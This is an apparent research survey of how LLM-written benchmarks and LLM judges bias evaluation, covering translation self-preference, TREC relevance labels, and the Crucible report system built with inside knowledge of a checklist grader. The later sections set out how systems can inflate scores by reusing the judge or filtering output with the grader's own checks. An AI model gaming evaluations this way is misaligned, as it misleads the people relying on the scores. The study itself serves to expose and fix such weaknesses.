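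An outside metric also leaves some link between a test and its author, because it still relies on the source text. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) describes a case where this probably matters. When testers have only a recording, they can use speech recognition to make the transcript that the metric needs. If the system under test uses the same recogniser, it translates the recogniser's mistakes, so its translation matches the faulty transcript. The researchers suspected that this inflated the scores, and left such cases out of their averages.

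### Easy texts and repeated patterns

Xu and colleagues propose two reasons why writing a test helps a model do well on it. The first is that a model asked to write a text and its translation together may avoid anything it cannot translate. They compared these texts with texts the models wrote without a reference translation. On MetricX's error scale, where lower is better, Gemini's Bemba score was 8.49 when it wrote only the source and 2.73 when it wrote both. The change was much smaller for GPT (5.33 to 4.76) and Claude (4.07 to 3.89).

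However, easier texts help every translator, and they bias the ranking only if they are especially easy for the model that wrote them. When the models wrote Bemba texts without references, self-bias weakened for Gemini (−0.591 to −0.515) but strengthened for GPT (−0.202 to −0.253) and Claude (−0.617 to −0.763). Self-bias therefore cannot come mainly from models avoiding difficult material.

Xu and colleagues favour the explanation that a model with a weak command of a language falls back on a few patterns of its own, which it handles better than its rivals do. They measured this with chrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of characters two texts share. For each text, they averaged its five highest scores against the same model's other texts, all on different topics, and did the same against each rival's texts.

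| Author of the Bemba texts | Similarity to its own texts | To the rivals' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 35.8 | 32.7 and 32.0 |
| GPT | 37.8 | 32.3 and 31.6 |
| Claude | 38.6 | 36.4 and 36.0 |

Each model's texts resemble one another more than they resemble the other models' texts. GPT's texts are the most distinctive and Claude's the least, yet self-bias in Bemba was smallest for GPT and largest for Claude. Three models are too few to settle whether distinctive texts lead to self-bias, but they evidently do not explain most of Claude's advantage.

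The most extreme pattern is degeneration, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. Xu and colleagues counted a text as degenerate if it contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. Each model wrote 400 texts in Bemba and Aymara, and 22.3% of Gemini's, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's were degenerate. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times. Gemini's own translation left out the repetition and ended the sentence normally, with "carrying out various other activities".

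Xu and colleagues treat such repairs as a direct source of self-bias, since a model that can clean up its own broken text will outscore rivals that copy the repetition. But the differences between models are very small. Gemini wrote 52 degenerate texts in Aymara, and its translations kept the repetition in 47 of them, compared with 49 for each rival. In Bemba it wrote 37 and kept the repetition in 30, compared with 32 for GPT and 35 for Claude. Claude had the largest self-bias even though it wrote no degenerate texts.

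### Why translation from English is different

Self-bias nearly vanished when the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara. All six values were between −0.15 and 0.15, and four were positive. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models being better at English than at the other two languages. All three models vary their vocabulary to a similar degree in English, so no model's texts have recognisable patterns that could give it an advantage when translating or grading.

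Some of this difference must come from the grading rather than from models' habits in the source texts, because it also appears when people write those texts. On the human-written FLORES texts, the models' bias as graders was −0.11, 0.05 and 0.10 for translation from English, compared with −0.302, −0.443 and −0.303 for translation into English.

One possibility is that a model recognises or prefers its own style, which is easier when the translation is in English. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that the models had picked from a shared list, so the wording gave no clue to which model had picked them. Without source labels, the judges showed no preference for their own selections, and even a slight bias against them. With labels, they gave higher scores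 to selections labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

Another possible explanation is that the model misreads the source text in the same way when it translates and when it grades. A model that takes a Bemba word for "river" to mean "road" will write "road" in its translation and later approve it, while marking down a rival that wrote "river". The misreading has the same effect as a faulty answer key. English source texts would rarely cause this problem, since all three models read English well. Xu and colleagues did not test which explanation is correct. Giving the judge a human translation of each source text could test this, because it would correct a misreading but leave a preference for style.

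The near-zero values also do not prove that the translations from English were graded well. A judge that could not read Bemba would grade more or less at random, so its self-bias would be close to zero.

### Choosing more varied texts

If repetitive texts cause self-bias, removing them should reduce it. Xu and colleagues tested this by drawing sets of 50 from each model's 200 texts in Aymara and Bemba. One set contained the texts least similar to the rest of that model's output, and another was random. The varied set produced less self-bias than the random one, or about the same. Claude's self-bias fell most, although none of its texts were degenerate.

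The filter takes little compute and needs no human benchmark, but it discards three-quarters of the texts. It also changes only which texts are used, not how the models grade. The human-written FLORES texts had a more varied vocabulary than the texts written by any of the three models, yet the models still favoured themselves by 0.30 to 0.44 places when grading FLORES translations. Better filtering alone is therefore unlikely to bring self-bias below that range.

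### Open-ended questions

To check that the effect was not limited to translation, Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended requests like those people send to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from different models. Each model wrote prompts in four languages and graded all three models' replies.

| Language of the prompts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
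| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that self-bias is close to zero in widely written languages and rises sharply in others, citing the averages for Gemini and Claude. But GPT favoured itself by about 0.2 places in all three languages in the table, so writing a benchmark in English does not reliably prevent self-bias.

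### When the peers are biased too

The formula uses the other models' judgements as a stand-in for a translation's real quality. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these models may be biased too, so the result measures only relative preference. This matters a great deal with three models. Suppose GPT, Claude and Gemini are equally good, but GPT and Claude always rank themselves first while Gemini is impartial. Gemini's average rank on its own test is 2. On each of the other tests it comes second or third equally often, so its average rank there is 2.5. The formula gives Gemini a self-bias of −0.5 although it has none.

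More generally, if each of n equally good models raises its own rank by d places on its own test, its rivals on that test each fall by d/(n − 1) places. The formula then gives a self-bias with an absolute value of d × n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 times the actual rise when n is 3.

The published ranks allow a cleaner comparison, because any two models can be compared on the third model's test, which neither of them made. The next table gives the first model's average lead over the second across the four languages, with results from the third model's test in bold.

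| Lead | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini over GPT | 0.30 | −0.29 | **0.05** |
| Gemini over Claude | 0.34 | **0.27** | −0.33 |
| GPT over Claude | **0.04** | 0.56 | −0.38 |

Every model does better against each rival on its own test than on the third model's test, so the main finding holds. But Gemini gains only 0.07 places against Claude and 0.25 against GPT, while GPT and Claude gain between 0.34 and 0.61, though the original formula had given Gemini and GPT almost the same self-bias.

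Human ratings would be a better standard, and studies that use them show self-preference in widely written languages too. *FiRE* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose translations by models from their own series more often than human annotators did, both from English to Chinese and from Russian to Chinese. In *DiscoX* (2025), a benchmark of long translations in specialist fields, OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first of four models, while human experts ranked them third. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ranked its own translations first, but in its case the experts agreed.

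A larger panel of models also helps, because each peer's own bias has less influence. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used a measure much like that of Xu and colleagues on medical answers, with eight models as both candidates and judges. All eight favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. With eight models, the peers' own bias inflates the result by only about a seventh under the simple assumptions above.

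### Separating the grader from the candidate

Besides filtering, Xu and colleagues recommend writing benchmarks in languages that the models know well. This is of limited use to the people who most need automated tests, because human-made tests are scarcest in languages that models know badly. Tests in those languages also need checking for flaws unrelated to self-bias. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined Icelandic benchmarks in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* and found that those with unchecked machine-written or machine-translated material commonly contained severely flawed items.

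Xu and colleagues also consider it safe for leading models to test much weaker ones. On Bemba, all three leading models ranked the open models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in the same order, with similar average ranks. They differed most on Qwen3, which GPT ranked about a quarter of a place lower than the others did. Gemini did not favour Gemma 3, which is also from Google. But the open models had not written or graded any of the tests, and the result does not cover candidates trained on the judge's output, which judges may also favour.

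Another approach is to give the judge an easier task. In *M-GATE* (2026), the candidates' translations go from English into another language and back, and three judges compare only the original English sentence with the final one. On a sample of 300, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with that of three professional annotators. Judges still scored their own model's work slightly higher, by 0.035, and most of the effect came from Google's judge. A round trip can also hide mistakes if the same model translates both ways, because the model can pick the wrong foreign word and then misread it in the same way, which restores the original English.

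Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, instead tell the judge what to look for. People wrote the benchmark's 3,456 inputs, and each input comes with rules for checking its translation. One input is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. Under the rule for this sentence, the feminine word is wrong, so the judge doesn't have to notice the word "men's" itself. Zouhar and colleagues measured self-bias in much the same way as Xu and colleagues, and found that it was considerable when the models judged without such rules and much smaller when they had them.

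## Search-engine tests with machine-written queries and relevance labels

Xu and colleagues had no human ratings for their translations, so they had to treat the rival models' rankings as the standard. Search-engine researchers do have human ratings, in a collection where people and language models each wrote some of the queries and both graded the results for every query. They can therefore measure the effect of machine-written queries separately from the effect of machine-made grades.

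### How a search test works

A search test needs documents, queries, and labels that record how relevant a document is to a query. Each system under test returns a ranked list for every query, and its lists together make up a run. Collections are too large to label in full by hand, so assessors label a pool made from the top results of all the runs. Even with pooling, assessors in one older test spent more than 700 hours labelling 86,000 documents, at a cost of about $15,000, according to *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023). The paper's own GPT-3.5 labels for a later pool of 10,828 passages cost $111.90.

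Most of these tests come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST. On many tasks, TREC assessors grade passages from 0 to 3, where 0 means irrelevant, 1 means related to the query but not an answer, 2 means a partial or unclear answer, and 3 means an exact answer.

Two scores turn these grades into a number between 0 and 1. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the grades of the returned passages, giving less weight to those further down the list, and divides by the total for the best possible list. MAP (mean average precision) treats each passage as either relevant or not. At the position of each relevant passage, it takes the share of results up to that point that are relevant. It then averages these shares over all the relevant passages for a query, and then over all queries.

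Suppose a system returns three passages with grades 3, 0 and 2, and nothing else in the collection is relevant. NDCG divides each grade by the base-2 logarithm of its position plus one (1, 1.58 and 2), and the results add up to 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order, 3, 2, 0, would give 4.26, so NDCG is 4/4.26, or 0.94. Average precision uses the share of passages that are relevant down to each relevant one. The relevant passages are first and third, so the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and their mean is 0.83.

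### One collection with both kinds of query and label

In *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) describe how the organisers drew 1,000 passages at random from a collection of 138 million and dropped those that GPT-4 rated as unclear on their own. GPT-4 and a version of T5, an older and much smaller language model, then each wrote a query for each remaining passage to answer. NIST's assessors rejected queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant results. They kept about a third of both the machine-written and the human queries they looked at: 18 of 49 from GPT-4, 13 of 48 from T5, and 51 of 147 that people had typed into Bing.

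Five groups submitted 35 runs. When humans labelled relevance for all queries, the human-written and machine-written queries ranked the runs similarly, with a Kendall's tau (the rank correlation defined earlier) of 0.85. GPT-4's queries slightly favoured systems that used a GPT model, while T5's queries had almost no such effect on systems that used T5. Systems related to the model that wrote the queries therefore gained little advantage here, although the two machine-written sets, of 18 and 13 queries, are too small to rule out a modest one.

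The labels matter much more. Since each machine-written query comes from a passage, the easiest answer key to build counts that passage as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, tried this on 31 of the runs, and tau fell from 0.82 to 0.16. The key left out most of the relevant passages, since assessors had found about 40 per query that answered it at least in part. When GPT-4 labelled the pool instead, tau was 0.86. From scatter plots, the researchers saw "little to no bias" towards systems built on the same model.

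A year later, an overlapping team analysed the same collection with a statistical model and reached a less reassuring conclusion. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) used all 82 queries, each with human and GPT-4 labels, to estimate how a system's score depends on whether humans or GPT-4 labelled the passages, which language models the system uses, and features such as query length. The next table gives the change in score when GPT-4's labels replace human ones. The first row is for systems that use neither GPT nor T5, and the other rows show how much more or less the remaining systems gained than those in the first row. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one.

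| Effect of GPT-4's labels | MAP | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with neither model | +0.069 (p < 0.001) | +0.207 (p < 0.001) |
| Extra for systems with GPT | +0.032 (p = 0.006) | +0.018 (p = 0.254) |
| Extra for systems with T5 | −0.001 (p = 0.927) | +0.008 (p = 0.688) |
| Extra for systems with both | −0.027 (p = 0.014) | +0.003 (p = 0.827) |

Rahmani and colleagues read the 0.032 as a small preference of GPT-4 for systems like itself. Such a preference should also have helped systems that combine GPT with T5, but they lost ground on MAP. Random labelling errors could also explain both results, since they would shrink the gaps between groups. Under human labels, the GPT systems scored 0.051 below the reference group on MAP and the combined systems scored 0.092 above it. Under GPT-4's labels, the GPT systems were only 0.019 below and the combined systems only 0.065 above.

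The p-value of 0.006 is also weaker evidence than it appears. The model has 5,740 observations (35 runs, 82 queries and two sets of labels), but the runs came from only five groups, and several were variants of one system. The model estimates a separate average score for each run, but not a separate effect of GPT-4's labels on each run's scores. The analysis therefore counts the 82 results from one run as more independent evidence about GPT systems than they are.

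The figures in the first row, 0.069 and 0.207, also need careful reading. In a model of this kind, they apply to a case in which every other measured feature is zero, including the number of words in the query. Neither is the average rise unless the researchers first centred these features on their averages, which the paper does not mention. On MAP, GPT-4's labels lowered the score by 0.011 for each word in the query, which alone would cancel the 0.069 for a query of average length. The plain comparison still clearly shows that GPT-4's labels inflate scores, because nearly all systems scored higher under them.

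### Why scores rise while the order mostly holds

GPT-4 graded more leniently than the assessors in the 2024 study by Rahmani and colleagues, labelling 41% of the passages irrelevant where the assessors labelled 62%. Most of the difference was in grade 1, which GPT-4 assigned more often. If GPT-4 raised the middle passage in the earlier example from 0 to 1, NDCG would rise from 0.94 to 0.97, but average precision would stay the same because TREC counts only grades 2 and 3 as relevant on this task. This probably helps explain why NDCG rose more than MAP. Leniency can also raise the best possible total, which would offset some of the gain in NDCG. There was little room for that here because queries had on average 22 passages with the top grade, so the best possible top ten often consisted entirely of 3s already.

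*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes overrating as a common tendency of language models, but they can also be stricter than human assessors. In the test by Faggioli and colleagues, GPT-3.5 judged 2,695 passages relevant, compared with 3,427 for the assessors. Its labels still ranked the systems much as the human labels did, with a tau of 0.86 on NDCG.

Raising or lowering every system's score by the same amount does not change their order. Disagreements about single passages are common, but they partly cancel out when averaged over many queries. The systems in the 2023 test also differed widely, with human-labelled NDCG scores from 0.24 to 0.70, so most pairs would keep their order even with quite large errors. The choice of metric also matters. On a Brazilian Portuguese collection, *NormasTCU* (2026) found a model's labels usable for comparing systems on NDCG but inadequate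 for comparing them on the plain share of relevant results in the top ten.

Favouritism that barely changes the overall ranking can still move a single system several places. In the 2023 test, the 13th run scored 0.549 and the 20th scored 0.532. If only the 20th run received an undeserved bonus of 0.018, the statistically insignificant NDCG figure in the table, it would rise to 13th place. This would reverse seven of the 595 pairs of runs and lower tau by only 0.02.

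### Whether machine labels can replace people

*UMBRELA* (2024) introduced a tool of the same name that has a language model, originally GPT-4o, grade passages for relevance. The tool is based on the method Microsoft uses for Bing. TREC used it in 2024 for a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search for passages and write answers from them. The tool's developers compared its labels from that track with those of NIST's assessors and found that the two sets ranked 75 runs similarly, with a tau of 0.89.

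The developers concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness", meaning the average performance of a whole system. They also tried having UMBRELA filter the passages for people to judge, and having people refine UMBRELA's labels. Neither procedure brought the results closer to those of fully manual labelling.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reject that conclusion. Their first objection concerns the top-ranked runs. Tau fell only to 0.84 when they dropped the 15 weakest runs, but it was 0.51 among the best 20 by human labels, meaning that about a quarter of the pairs were ordered differently under the two sets of labels. UMBRELA's top run came fifth under human labels, and the top run under human labels came sixth under UMBRELA.

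Tau can be high across many runs even when the top runs are in almost any order. Seventy-five runs form 2,775 pairs, but only 190 of these are within the top 20. If a judge ranked the top 20 at random, reversing half of those 190 pairs, and got every other pair right, tau would be 0.93, which is higher than UMBRELA's 0.89. Researchers mostly use a test collection to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, so they depend on comparisons among the top systems, which contribute little to tau.

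The 0.51 does not prove that UMBRELA judges badly, because a second team of human assessors might also have ranked the top 20 differently from the first. Good systems have similar scores, and people had labelled results for only 27 queries. Faggioli and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which two sets of human labels gave a tau of 0.90, but that figure also covers all the systems compared, not just the best ones. Without a comparison between two sets of human labels for the top 20, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from using a machine.

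### A judge is also a ranking method

The second, more fundamental objection is that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem," as Ian Soboroff of NIST puts it in a remark quoted by Clarke and Dietz. A relevance judge and a search system both take a query and a passage and predict how relevant the passage is. The search system then sorts its results by those predictions. Anyone can therefore turn a judge into a search system by using the judge's grades to sort passages.

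If an evaluation then uses the same judge, that system will score close to perfect whether or not the judge is right. The same effect occurs when a model takes an exam for which it wrote the answer key.

Faggioli and colleagues, including Clarke and Dietz, had raised this circularity problem in 2023. They also considered two replies. The first is that the judge might need too much computation to use as a search system, but this fails if a less demanding method first finds a few dozen candidates and the judge only reorders those. The second is that the judge might have facts that the search system lacks. But if people supply those facts, the evaluation still depends on human work, and if a program collects them, a search system can collect them too.

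Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo tested the danger by entering two runs in the 2024 track. For the first, they pooled results from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt, and had a language model compare the best passages in pairs. They designed this run to exploit automatic grading, and it came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human labels. For the second, they reordered the results of the organisers' baseline with a different judging prompt. This moved the baseline from seventh to third under UMBRELA, and from ninth to fourth under human labels. Adding a judge as the last step can therefore improve a search system under human labels too, so honest developers have good reason to do it.

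### What happens when every system adopts the judge

Clarke and Dietz then simulated a track in which every participant had done so. They reordered each submitted run by the UMBRELA labels that the organisers had used for grading, keeping the original order where grades were equal. This improved the results when judged by human labels. Clarke and Dietz scored the reordered runs with both UMBRELA's labels and human ones, and compared the two rankings of the runs.

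| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, reordered runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | not given |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

The fall to 0.63 is measured from 0.84 because the developers' figure of 0.89 includes the 15 weakest runs. The fall among the top 20 is small because most of the disagreement predated any system's adoption of the judge. The −0.40 comes from only five runs, which form ten pairs, and the two sets of labels ranked seven of those pairs in opposite orders.

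The score inflation is harder to dispute. Twelve reordered runs had an NDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels, which would leave almost no room for improvement, but the same runs scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels.

Those narrow ranges also suggest that circularity does not explain the whole drop in tau. Reordering every run with the same judge made the runs more alike. Even two teams of human assessors would agree less on how to rank such similar runs. A fair control would reorder the runs with one judge and grade them with an unrelated one. If tau fell nearly as far, the similarity of the runs would explain most of the drop. The simulation is also an extreme case, because it used the same stored labels for reordering and grading. A participant who ran UMBRELA separately would get slightly different labels, and one who used another model might get very different ones.

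Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested the claim that judging and ranking are one task by using re-rankers as judges. A re-ranker is a model that reorders the results of a first, less compute-intensive search. The researchers converted the outputs of eight re-rankers from three families into labels of relevant or irrelevant. On five years of TREC data, these labels matched or beat UMBRELA's agreement with human assessors in about 40 to 50% of comparisons, which strongly supports the claim.

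Meng and colleagues also had each re-ranker judge nine search systems: a classic word-matching search alone, and the same search followed by each of the eight re-rankers. The judges rated the system containing their own re-ranker highest, then those with re-rankers from the same family, then the rest. In this experiment only one competitor resembles the judge, whereas in Clarke and Dietz's simulation every system adopted the same judge. Having only one such competitor damages a ranking more, because its rivals get no similar bonus.

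### The developers' later results

UMBRELA's developers have since helped to run a second evaluation, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). Its queries were longer, and an automated process wrote them from clusters of related questions. The organisers used several models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family as judges instead of one, and TREC (2025) records this as a majority vote. People labelled passages for 22 of the 105 queries. Upadhyay and colleagues again call the automatic labels a "reliable run-level surrogate" for human ones, but note more disagreement on individual queries.

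This time, the automatic labels did not inflate the scores. The best run had an NDCG of 0.676 with the models' labels and 0.693 with human assessors' labels, and most other runs also scored slightly lower with the models' labels. This may be because the models were instructed not to count passing mentions and to lower the grade of a passage that contained much irrelevant material.

In the published scores, the same ten runs lead under human and automatic labels, and the first two are in the same order. The automatic labels reverse 11 of the 45 pairs among these ten, which gives a tau of 0.51. But in all 11 pairs the human scores differ by less than 0.018, and six of the ten runs lie within 0.013 of one another. With 22 queries, differences this small are unlikely to mean much under any labels.

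There is also little sign that the judges favoured systems built on related models. One judge was a Qwen model, and a run named qwen_splade was the only one of the ten whose score did not fall. But the organisers' run, which used a Qwen re-ranker, lost 0.032, more than the average loss for the ten, and stayed in seventh place.

The two camps disagree less about the data than about which systems the data should be used to assess. The developers compared systems that people had submitted, few of which contained a relevance judge in 2024, and their conclusion holds up well for those systems. Clarke and Dietz are concerned with later systems, built once the judge is public and system builders have learned that adding it improves their results. A good correlation on last year's systems can't show how well the judge will assess those later ones, and a simulation in which everyone copies the judge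 exactly gives something close to the worst case.

The views of some researchers involved have moved closer. Nick Craswell of Microsoft co-wrote both the 2025 track's overview and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), which repeats the simulation and proposes safeguards. One safeguard is to reserve a model for grading and keep it out of every system under test. Dietz and colleagues concede that models trained on overlapping text may share a bias anyway. Organisers of an open competition would also struggle to enforce such a rule.

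Another proposal is to have several models vote on the labels, leaving out any model related to the system being tested. However, search systems are normally all scored against the same labels. If a different judge is left out for a GPT-based system than for a Qwen-based one, the two are scored against different labels, and a gap between their scores may reflect the change of judges. Using only judges unrelated to any of the systems would avoid this, but there may not be any.

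Dietz and colleagues also describe a test that needs no relevance judge because the correct result is known in advance. The design company Canva has a language model invent an item, several similar items, and queries from a user trying to find the first item again. The test avoids the problem that ruined the source-passage key in the 2023 collection, where dozens of other passages also answered the query. The method works for finding a particular file but not for most web searches, which have many good answers. Canva's search system contained no language model, and the company followed the synthetic tests with experiments on real users.

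## Report-writing systems that anticipate the grader's checklist

Clarke and Dietz showed that a search system can score higher by using the same relevance judge as its graders. One defence is to have people write part of the evaluation, so that no system can reproduce it. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on systems that write reports, using an automated grader that worked from checklists people had written. A system built with knowledge of how the grader worked still scored higher, and knowledge of the checklists as well raised its score almost to the maximum.

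### How checklist grading works

Researchers call the items on such a checklist "nuggets", and each is usually a question with one or more acceptable answers. For a report about the weedkiller Roundup, one nugget was "What do the RoundUp lawsuits allege?" The grader goes through the report sentence by sentence, notes which questions it answers, and checks whether each cited document supports the sentence that cites it.

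Dietz and colleagues report four measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of the checklist's questions that the report answers.
- **Density** is the number of questions answered, divided by the number of sentences.
- **Relevant sentences** is the share of sentences that answer at least one question.
- **Citation support** is the share of citations that support their sentence.

Suppose a checklist has 12 questions and a report has ten sentences with one citation each. If six of the sentences together answer nine of the questions, and eight of the citations support their sentences, then coverage is 0.75, density is 0.9, the share of relevant sentences is 0.6 and citation support is 0.8. None of these scores reflects whether the report is well organised or easy to read.

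The test used 19 report requests from the 2024 NeuCLIR track at TREC and a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian. Assessors read relevant documents in the original languages and wrote a checklist of 10 to 20 questions for each request, without help from a language model. Dietz and colleagues knew of no other public collection with checklists made entirely by people. The grading program, Auto-ARGUE, ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

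### A system that writes its own checklist

The researchers built a system called Crucible, which also runs on Llama and writes its own checklist before writing a report. It retrieves documents, generates questions and answers from them, merges duplicates and keeps the 20 questions it rates highest. For each question, it looks for a passage that contains the answer and condenses the passage into one sentence with one citation. The report consists of these sentences, ordered by the ranking of their questions.

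Crucible can score well even when its checklist differs from the grader's. One of its questions was how many Roundup cases the manufacturer, Bayer, had lost. The resulting sentence also mentioned the claim that Roundup contained a carcinogenic ingredient, which answered the assessors' question about what the lawsuits allege. Sometimes the two lists share a question, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a man named Dewayne Johnson.

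### What each kind of knowledge was worth

Dietz and colleagues studied three kinds of inside knowledge, the first of which is knowledge of the evaluation's design. Crucible's developers knew that the grader would check for answers to questions and for supported citations. To estimate how much this knowledge helped, the researchers compared Crucible with GINGER, another system organised around nuggets but built for a different TREC task with a different grader.

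The second is knowledge of the grader's checks. Crucible ran these checks on its own sentences and dropped any sentence that failed, but it still used its own checklist. The third is knowledge of the human checklist, which the researchers only simulated, by giving Crucible the assessors' questions in place of its own.

| What Crucible had | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A design suited to the evaluation | All four | 16% to 100% above GINGER |
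| The grader's citation check | Citation support | +18% to +20% |
| The grader's coverage check | Density | +11% to +140% |
| The grader's coverage check | Relevant sentences | +3% to +7% |
| The human checklist | Coverage | +44% to +59% |
| The human checklist and both checks | All four | Scores of 0.97 to 0.99 |

The percentages are relative gains, and the ranges below the first row cover short, medium and long reports. The coverage check raised density most in the longest reports, which could contain up to 20 sentences per question and so had the most to remove. It usually lowered coverage because it can only remove sentences.

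The comparison with GINGER provides the least evidence about the effect of inside knowledge, because Crucible and GINGER differ in many other ways. GINGER groups passages into clusters and summarises them, and its released version produces no citations, so the researchers had to add them. A bug also left the instructions out of Crucible's prompts. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), the team's paper on Crucible, gives scores with the instructions restored.

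| System | Coverage | Relevant sentences | Citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible, without the grader's checks | 0.584 | 0.805 | 0.595 |
| Crucible, with both checks | 0.562 | 0.826 | 0.932 |
| BulletPoints | 0.508 | 0.468 | 0.835 |
| GINGER | 0.230 | 0.219 | 0.450 |
| GPTResearcher | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.571 |

BulletPoints was one of the best systems in the original NeuCLIR task, and GPTResearcher is a general-purpose research tool. Crucible and BulletPoints, the two systems built for this task, cover at least twice as much of the checklist as GINGER and GPTResearcher. Much of Crucible's lead over GINGER may therefore come from being designed for the task. Developers are supposed to design for the task, so this is a problem only if the system neglects qualities that readers want but the grader ignores. Crucible's reports are strings of self-contained sentences, and the scores don't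 show whether people like reading them.

Sharing a model with the grader was not enough to score well. GINGER's coverage fell from 0.230 to 0.167 when it ran on Llama, the grader's model, instead of GPT-4o, although this may only mean that Llama is worse at writing reports.

### How predictable a checklist is

Crucible received the exact human checklist, so the gain of 44 to 59% is what a system would get from predicting the checklist perfectly. Real systems are far from predicting it that well. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that writes checklists in much the same way as Crucible, but for graders to use. For a request about the Murchison meteorite, they matched ten generated questions with ten written by assessors. Only two pairs were clearly equivalent, including one about where the meteorite fell. The other eight covered similar topics but needed different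 answers or different levels of detail.

Crucible's results at TREC 2025 also suggest that it predicted human checklists only moderately well. The HLTCOE team entered ten runs in RAGTIME, a track on writing reports from news in four languages. *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* (Dietz, Li and colleagues) reports that nine of them had coverage between 0.30 and 0.35 under automatic grading, close to the track median of 0.33.

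In DRAGUN, a track on checking news articles, people compared the submitted questions with the assessors' own, giving one point for a very similar question and half a point for a similar one. The team's best set scored 0.62, against a median of 0.57. Questions may be easier to guess when everyone starts from the same article. But the team found no strong link between how well its questions matched on a topic and how well its report on that topic scored.

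A machine-written checklist is easier to predict, because a candidate can run the same model on the same documents. Suppose a checklist contains 20 of the 100 reasonable questions about a topic. Two such lists drawn at random would share four questions on average, but two lists that the same model wrote and ranked by the same rules could share nearly all 20.

Having people edit the list afterwards makes it only somewhat harder to anticipate. If editors only delete items, the model proposed every remaining question, and a candidate that uses a similar model can propose them too. The limit on a report's length offers some protection, because a candidate can't answer every question it generates. In the TREC 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), four models proposed the items, GPT-4.1 merged them, and assessors rewrote, split and reweighted the result, as Upadhyay and colleagues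 describe. Rewriting makes a list less predictable than deleting does, but the models still choose most of the subjects.

### Whether the citations really improved

No human graders scored Crucible's reports on the 19 NeuCLIR requests, but the researchers themselves compared two reports on the Roundup request, one from the basic system and one written with the grader's checks and the human checklist. They disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. Some valued the basic report's figures on court cases and settlements. The other report named the companies and people involved more clearly, and one researcher trusted its citations more.

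The 2025 tracks provide better evidence. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz and colleagues report that under automatic grading in RAGTIME, filtering with the grader's citation check raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. All the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people graded the citations, three versions of Crucible scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The researchers conclude that their filter exposed a weakness in the automatic grader.

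That conclusion is probably right, but this contrast is weak evidence for it. All three versions that people graded in the RAG track used the citation filter, so the differences between their scores do not show the filter's effect. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) has since reported human grades for the same three versions. The citation support figures in the next table come from the two tracks' own overviews and differ slightly from those above.

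| Version of Crucible | RAG track, people | RAG track, GPT-OSS 120B | RAGTIME, mostly people | RAGTIME, Auto-ARGUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation check only | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Citation and coverage checks | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Both checks, answers withheld | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

In the last version, the model looked for passages without seeing the expected answer. Dietz and colleagues suggest that seeing it may lead the model to write sentences that the document doesn't support.

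In RAGTIME, the human grades for these three versions are almost as close together as the automatic ones, so the similar automatic scores don't prove that Auto-ARGUE missed differences people would have seen. In the RAG track, another automatic judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, gave higher scores than people did but ranked the three versions in the same order. Automatic grading can evidently work when the system has not filtered its sentences with the grader's own check.

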